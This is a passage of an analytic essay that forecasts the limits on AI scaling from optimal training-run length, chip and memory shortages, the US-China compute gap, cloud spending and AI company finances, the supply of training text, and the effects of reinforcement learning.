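This is largest when *L* = 1/ln *G*. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. *G* is then about 4, and the best length is 8.6 months. If the past trend continued, training runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the optimal training run. If algorithms bring a tenfold gain each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess elsewhere, the same formula gives an optimal length of 4.6 months. Some developers may already have training runs that long.

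Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as developers add computing power. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the fivefold yearly growth, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year. If they instead account for a third of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, it would slow to 2.9-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but they would then reach the limits on chips and electricity sooner.

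### The shortage of chips

The best-documented shortage of 2025 and 2026 has been in chip production, although Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Chip output can grow only as fast as the scarcest of these three inputs. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

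The scarcest input to AI chips has already changed once, from packaging to memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, until TSMC expanded it. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies used almost the entire world supply of memory. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

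Logic dies are probably the next bottleneck. AI chips took only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. That will become harder as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process and AI takes a larger share of capacity. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) already reported shortages of 3-nanometer wafers, memory and data center space. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia chips almost two generations old.

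Chip supply has nevertheless kept growing fast. An October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 measures total capacity and includes the 2023 surge.

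Chip supply is also ahead of the pace needed for the training run in the 2024 study. The study estimated that the world would need close to 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 for one developer to have enough for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that better chips for the same money account for a factor of about 1.5 in the 2.5-fold annual growth. To sustain that growth, buyers have to spend about 1.7 times as much on chips each year as the year before. Electricity use grows at about the same rate as spending because each dollar spent on chips keeps adding about the same number of watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

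This could make electricity the main limit again. By late 2025, AI data centers worldwide had capacity comparable to New York State's peak demand. If that means about 30 gigawatts, growth of 1.7 times a year would take it past 100 gigawatts in early 2028. Epoch AI and EPRI had considered it plausible that global capacity would exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030. I doubt grids with five-year queues could easily keep up, though a slower supply of memory would also slow demand for power.

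Data centers can be built fairly quickly, with a gigawatt site taking about two years. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the record, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, the largest figure in Epoch AI's list of planned sites. The seven-month trend would require about 6 million by then, so growth in the record may soon slow.

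Even so, Hyperion could support a training run a third as large as the one Epoch AI projected in 2024 for 2030. Its 3.7 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their peak speed, could perform about 7 × 10^28 operations in nine months.

### The gap between China and the US

China has a much smaller supply of AI computing power than the US. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In a November 2026 Epoch AI study, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site, possibly used by ByteDance, that has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 388,000 in 2027.

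Memory is the main problem for Huawei too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this lead will shrink to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. The product of the two, Nvidia's lead in total computing power, falls from about 200 times to about 100 times. If the American build-out stalled before 2028, Chinese chips could not keep the compute trend going.

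### A growing share of the world's chips

If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest training run grows 5-fold, the run's share of that computing power doubles every year. The table starts with a run that uses 2% of the total and assumes runs stay the same length.

| Year | Largest run | World supply | Share used by the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 125 | 4% |
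| 2 | 25 | 313 | 8% |
| 3 | 125 | 781 | 16% |
| 4 | 625 | 1,953 | 32% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 4,883 | 64% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 12,207 | 128% |

Starting from 2% of the world's AI chips, the run would need all of them after 5.6 years. That starting share is realistic, since *AI in 2030* put it at about 2.5% in 2025. But no developer will ever get all the chips. If one company held a third of them and used 80% of those for one run, as in the 2024 electricity estimate, it would reach its limit after 3.7 years.

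The result depends heavily on the fivefold growth rate, which is disputed. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, but developers rarely publish their training compute, and there is little data on closed models since early 2025. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that this leaves room for exceptions and that the largest Claude models may well have used more.

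Slower growth in the largest run would put the limit much further off:

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Years from 2% to 10% of supply | Years from 2% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| 3 times | 8.8 | 21 |

The starting share could also be much lower than 2%. With chips running at 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days needs only about 16,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the roughly 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. Reinforcement learning probably uses chips less efficiently, which would raise the share, but a developer with runs of this size could still make them many times larger without waiting for new factories.

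But developers need chips for much more than their largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. It used about half for research and training and half to serve users. A developer's total computing power is therefore a better guide than the size of its largest run to how soon world chip supply will limit it.

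OpenAI and Anthropic have limited room to keep expanding their computing power faster than the world total. Together they probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5 times a year, they will reach that share in three years.

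After that, the two companies could keep increasing their computing power fourfold a year only if the whole industry did the same. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI infrastructure, already close to $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the companies' growth would fall to the rate of world supply, 2.5 times a year. Their computing power would then double every nine months instead of every six, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model the growth of the time horizon would slow in proportion. Even if spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each new generation would be better than the last.

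## Spending, revenue and debt

A developer's computing power grows for two reasons: each dollar buys more of it every year, and the developer spends more dollars. The two effects multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

Most of the recent growth came from spending. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) compared the largest training systems of 2024, which had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion, with OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026 at $22–28 billion. This implies that spending grows 2.35 times a year, while computing power per dollar rose about 1.4 times a year. The money for a budget that more than doubles annually has to come from customers, lenders, or shareholders who accept losses now in the hope of profits later.

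### The cloud companies' budgets

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital spending (on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) in 2026, according to figures from their earnings reports that Fitzgerald (2026) added up in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year before. The 2026 total is nearly three times the total two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Spending has therefore grown 1.7-fold a year, the same rate at which chip spending must grow to keep the supply of AI computing power growing 2.5-fold a year.

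Fitzgerald expects spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, only 1.4 times the 2026 figure of roughly $700 billion. If each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, the total bought would roughly double rather than grow 2.5-fold. But early figures can be too low. In January 2026, the companies' plans for the year totaled about $640 billion.

The bigger problem is that the four companies are running out of spare cash. Their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Amazon told investors that it can fund its plans and that its cloud business can grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Even so, revenue growing by a factor of 1.4 a year can't support spending growing by a factor of 1.7 a year for long.

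### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic began publishing audited-style accounts only when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the company's November 2 filing. OpenAI is still private, so its numbers come from leaks, such as those reported in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

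| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Growth on a year earlier | Almost 3 times | 12 times |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter. Four quarters at that rate would multiply revenue by 35, so a slowdown was inevitable. Four quarters of 47% growth would still multiply it by 4.7.

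Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion of compute payments. Anthropic can pay these bills only if its revenue keeps rising steeply. Still, it has a good reason to sign long contracts, since it blames its operating loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more.

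OpenAI has less financial room. Its annualized revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at that rate. It has also struggled to raise another $20 billion. Some of its customers have probably gone to Anthropic and Google, so the market as a whole may still be growing.

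### Borrowing, and the autumn sell-off

The cloud companies are borrowing more as their free cash flow shrinks. The Bank of England estimates that the largest of them will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These companies owe more than $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts.

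Much of the borrowing happens outside the companies. Meta, for example, is funding 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease starting in 2028 and 2029. In deals of this kind, a separate company typically borrows from private lenders to build the data center and repays them from the rent. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing" because the tenant takes on an obligation much like a debt but doesn't report it as one.

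The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If that customer's revenue disappoints, the chipmaker loses both a sale and an investment. The Bank thinks such links make trouble in one part of the financial system increasingly likely to spread to others. It also suggests that AI companies' heavy borrowing may be pushing up interest rates for everyone.

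Shareholders have become nervous too. In the week before the report, companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue and a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%.

But investors are still funding AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, in the same week as the $4 trillion loss. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the offering the largest IPO in history. Two weeks later the shares traded 45% above the offer price. Investors seem to be getting pickier about which AI companies they fund, which is bad for OpenAI but doesn't yet amount to a general loss of confidence.

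### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

In the spring of 2025 Nesov argued that training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If the cost of the largest training system keeps growing by a factor of 2.35 a year, it will reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible and the 2030 figure probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable and commercially successful by then. Once budgets stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power each dollar buys.

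He estimated that total compute grows 3.55-fold a year, measured from GPT-4's system in 2022 to the one planned for 2026. Without budget growth, it would grow 1.4-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise from under seven months to 25. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If budgets then stopped growing, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter on the essay expected a milder slowdown. He multiplied annual growth in chip production (1.3 times) by annual improvement in the chips (1.2 times) to get growth of 1.56 times a year, which is 2.8 times slower than before rather than 3.7 times slower. Chip designers could also cut their prices, since their profit makes up much of the cost of a data center. Nesov replied that even removing all avoidable profit would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

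So far, the build-out has kept up with Nesov's schedule. He expected a 2026 system equal to about 1.1 million H100s, and the largest site now has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Spending has grown faster than he expected. The four cloud companies are together spending close to $770 billion this year, which is more than five times the cost of his $140 billion system for 2028 and about the amount he doubted anyone could raise for one system in 2030. If their spending kept growing 1.7 times a year, it would exceed $6 trillion in 2030, and a $770 billion system would cost about an eighth of that.

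That makes 2028 look a little too early for the slowdown. If spending grows 2.35-fold a year, a spending limit ten times higher than Nesov assumed delays the slowdown by only 2.7 years.

The main reply to Nesov is that revenue can pay for the growth. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue growing that fast could cover budgets growing 2.35-fold a year, and the better models funded by those budgets would bring in more revenue.

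Writing in the spring, Todd wondered whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's pace once it could no longer catch up by taking market share. In the third quarter the two companies grew at almost the same rate. Their combined revenue of $27 billion was roughly five and a half times that of a year earlier, but over the quarter it grew at an annualized rate of 4.7-fold, the same as in 2025. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn suggests slower combined growth in the fourth quarter.

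Revenue is also still small next to the spending. OpenAI and Anthropic earned $27 billion in the third quarter, about an eighth of the four cloud companies' capital spending. If that spending keeps growing 1.7 times a year, revenue would catch up in about two years if it grew fivefold each year, three and a half years if it tripled, and more than 12 years if it doubled. This is a crude comparison, because the cloud companies also build for other customers and the AI developers have costs besides computing. But it shows how much the build-out depends on revenue continuing to at least triple every year.

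When every developer has more money and chip factories can't keep up with demand, part of the money raises prices, so extra revenue buys proportionally less compute. Todd found that the price of renting chips, which used to fall about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026.

### How many times spending can triple

Suppose spending starts at $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' plans for 2026, and world output is $120 trillion and grows 5% a year including inflation. Spending then starts at 0.6% of world output. The table shows how many years it would take to reach larger shares.

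| Yearly growth in spending | Years to 2% of world output | Years to 5% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.35 times (Nesov's rate for training systems) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 times (the rate since 2024) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.4 times (roughly Fitzgerald's guess for 2027) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 9.7 |

Spending can triple twice before it reaches 5% of world output, which is about twice the share spent on the world's armed forces. A third tripling would take it to 14%, more than half of what the world now invests in everything from housing to factories. Starting from $1 trillion, to allow for other companies' spending, makes each date in the top row less than four months earlier.

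Economic growth from AI would raise these limits, but not by much. If AI doubled world output, spending could keep growing threefold a year for only another eight months. At 1.7-fold growth a year, spending would reach 5% in about 2030. That would be an enormous sum for an industry to raise, and lenders could well refuse long before then.

### What a financing shock would stop

If lenders and shareholders lost confidence, developers would cut new orders first, canceling or postponing data centers. Developers that depend on outside money, such as OpenAI, would have to cut the most. Existing contracts would slow the cuts somewhat. Google's parent company alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments that it can't simply drop.

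The chips already installed would keep running. Their owners have paid for them, so running them makes sense as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. If an owner went bankrupt, creditors would take over the chips and rent them out, perhaps cheaply. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years. Existing models would also remain available, including any that were already dangerous.

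Installed AI computing power would keep growing even after a severe cut in spending, and would level off only if purchases stopped completely. Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, so the latest year's sales make up about 60% of everything installed. If spending on chips halved and stayed there, while chips kept improving 1.5-fold per dollar a year, installed computing power would still grow about 45% a year, doubling in about 22 months instead of nine.

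AI progress would probably slow later than compute growth, since researchers would still have ideas to test on the chips they had. Another commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. By the same reasoning, if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

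## Training text and material for reinforcement learning

Developers need training material as well as money and chips. Larger models need more text to use their compute well, and people write new text far more slowly than developers add chips.

### How the need for text grows

Developers count text in tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers), so

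training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The Chinchilla experiments of 2022 found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. With *k* tokens per parameter, a model needs

tokens = √(*k* × training compute / 6)

Because the text needed grows with the square root of compute, fivefold growth in compute requires only 2.2 times as much text. But web text grows far more slowly, at 3% a year according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

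### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the stock of text. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token is four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most public training sets, had about 130 trillion tokens.

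Much of this text is too poor or repetitive to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, and that training on the usable part several times would be equivalent to having three to five times as much. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would reach 400 trillion in about four years. The median estimate for when the stock would be used up was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

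The date when training text runs out is less uncertain than the amount of text available. If there is four times as much text as estimated, it would run out 19 months later, because the amount used in training grows by a factor of 2.4 each year.

### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula to their results:

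effective tokens = *U* + 15 × *U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

*U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of extra passes over them. Four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes over the same text. Kim and colleagues found that after enough passes, the model starts memorizing its training text and gets worse on new text. They delayed this with a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, and improved results further by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. Together, these methods matched the standard approach with about a fifth of the data. However, their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, and the largest public training sets have 200,000 times as many.

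Newer measurements suggest that the useful number of passes depends on the model's size and the number of training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is nearly as good as new text. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of new ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion, the largest they tested.

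### Why sparse models need more text

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that text will run out sooner than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3.1 405B. Many newer models are also sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but it raises the number of tokens needed per active parameter from 40 to about 120 for a model that uses one parameter in eight, and to about 240 for one that uses one in 32.

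The table shows how many tokens a model would need under each rule:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 45 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 4 × 10^27 | 115 trillion | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Nesov expected a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP to be possible in 2026. At 240 tokens per parameter, it would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion he cites for all of Common Crawl before filtering. It would also use up the adjusted stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues expected to last until training runs reached 5 × 10^28 FLOP. With compute growing fivefold a year, the stock would run out about a year and a half sooner.

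Repeating training text closes part of the gap. The largest training set that Nesov cites, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had 40 trillion tokens. Ten passes over it would supply 400 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 220 trillion new ones if a repeated token is worth half as much as a new one. That may be optimistic, because Chai and Xiong tested only small models that use all their parameters for every token, and in their formula repetition does more harm as the total number of parameters rises.

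A developer short of text could also build a less sparse model. At 40 tokens per parameter, the 2026 run would need only 163 trillion tokens. The developer would lose some of the efficiency of a sparser model, so the shortage would slow progress at a given budget rather than stop it suddenly.

One commenter on Nesov's essay suspected that very large training sets are already repetitive, since 20 explanations of the Schrödinger equation teach a model little more physics than 10 do. Another replied that more text still helps with rare subjects, which may appear only once in 100 billion tokens. If the first commenter is right, extra passes over a set of 40 trillion tokens would help less than the experiments on small sets suggest.

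A shortage of text doesn't seem to have slowed pretraining in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than before, and Anthropic's kept falling. But most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which requires at most 63 trillion tokens, or 40 trillion used about one and a half times each. Training compute growing fivefold a year would take 2.3 years to get from 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the 2026 results don't really test Nesov's argument.

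### Generated text and other kinds of data

Models can write far more text than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on model-written text clearly helps when a stronger model wrote it. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, for example, was trained on examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and then needed very little reinforcement learning to score well. This is a good way for weaker models to catch up, but it isn't available to the strongest model.

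Some evidence suggests that a model can improve without a stronger teacher. Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate another of the same size and design, and the student reached a lower loss. Generated text also works well when a program can check it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned entirely from generated geometry problems and solutions.

Without such checks, errors can build up. When each new model trains on the output of the last, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic because rare kinds of text gradually disappear. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a newer study that also found a gradual decline and a method that can contain it. Developers choose and filter their training text, so they are unlikely to train indiscriminately on their last model's output. A bigger uncertainty is whether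 filtered text can keep improving models in subjects where no program can tell good answers from bad.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, too little to prevent a shortage of training data. Private messages and closed social media platforms contain about as much text as the upper estimates for the indexed web, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy.

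Cost alone no longer rules out paying people to write training text. Ten million people writing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That amount is now comparable to what four cloud companies spend on data centers and equipment, though it looked absurd in 2024. Buying smaller amounts of expert material makes more sense, and demand for it is growing quickly. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports that revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells finished training sets, grew about 18-fold in a year.

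### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text in another way, because the model writes the solutions it learns from. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, generated about 2 trillion tokens this way. The scarce material is then problems that are difficult, varied and checkable.

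Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models anything new or only makes them use what they already know more reliably. The main evidence for the second view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each try,

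pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will solve it at least once in 256 tries about 92% of the time. If training raises that chance to 80%, the model's single-try score improves greatly, even though it could already solve the problem given enough tries.

This is largely what they found. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of math and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The correct answers weren't mostly lucky guesses. An original model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it solved.

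Several studies support this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing more answers within the token limit or getting more of the finished answers right. Solving problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens of a model's answer can bring its performance close to that of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

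The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model failed 29 math problems before training and solved them afterwards, though the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But the study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't have done before with any amount of extra computation while answering.

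The difference between reliability and new ability matters much less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises that rate to 99.5%, the model finishes 37% of the time. It can now do a job that was practically impossible before, even though it hasn't learned any new kind of step. The studies by Yue and Yang test problems with short answers, where a few hundred attempts are often enough to make up for an unreliable model.

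The tested models were also much smaller than frontier models. AI systems have since proved new theorems, so they aren't limited to solutions people have already written down. These proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, but they make the strictest version of the "nothing new" view less plausible as a forecast. Training is also useful when it only makes an existing ability reliable, because an ability that a model uses once in a million attempts has little practical value.

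Reinforcement learning does have limits when the model, method and problems stay the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems solved followed an S-curve:

gain = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* the ceiling, *C* the compute used, *M* the compute that brings half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness. A curve fitted to results up to 50,000 chip-hours accurately predicted those at 100,000. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and larger models also had higher ceilings. More compute alone eventually stops helping, but developers can raise the ceiling by improving the method or training larger models.

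### A gain that developers can get only once

Reinforcement learning started out using so little compute that developers could increase it very quickly without spending much more in total. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much as o1, released four months earlier. The table shows what further tenfold increases cost if pretraining compute stays at 1:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total compute | Increase in total |
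|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total compute by 9%, while the last multiplies it by 5.5. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The next tenfold increase then takes 17 months rather than four if total compute grows fivefold a year, and two and a half years if it grows only 2.5-fold a year.

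Some developers may have reached that point in 2025. xAI's chart for Grok 4, released that July, showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. It predicted perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from cheap increases in reinforcement learning compute.

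Ord also argued that further increases in reinforcement learning would improve models little. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on a math competition from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord roughly estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which nobody can afford. Longer thinking helps more for the same proportional increase, but the developer pays for it each time someone uses the model.

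Epoch AI replies that Ord's evidence is thin because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Developers also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was so cheap, and they have probably improved it since. Khatri and colleagues' recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older method did, though at a much smaller scale than o1. As for the cost of thinking longer, Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year.

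*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, used the one-time-gain argument to predict that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Models kept improving at the faster rate through most of 2026, more than a year after Grok 4, which counts against the idea that the gains would end as soon as reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining. But the argument could still be right about reinforcement learning. Better pretraining may have made up for slower gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's loss curve suggests, or the largest developers may have had more room to scale up reinforcement learning than Ord thought. No leading developer seems to have published the share of its compute that went to reinforcement learning in 2026, so outsiders can't tell how much of the one-time gain is left.

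## How fast algorithms improve

Developers have got more capability out of each unit of compute in many ways, including scaling up reinforcement learning, designing better models, using cleaner text and tuning training runs. Estimates of the combined effect range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. If the high estimates are right, a shortage of chips or money would slow AI progress much less than the last few sections suggest.

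### Comparing models of different dates

The simplest estimate compares two models trained with similar amounts of compute at different dates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did much better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to work out how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, and estimated that efficiency had improved two- to fivefold a year.

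Comparing a single pair of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Twelve months at that rate would bring a 244-million-fold gain in efficiency. Studies therefore pool many models. Some find the least training compute needed to reach a given score at each date and measure how fast it falls. Others fit a formula that relates ability to compute and release date. Both methods rely on guesses about the compute of most closed models, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare models released several years apart.

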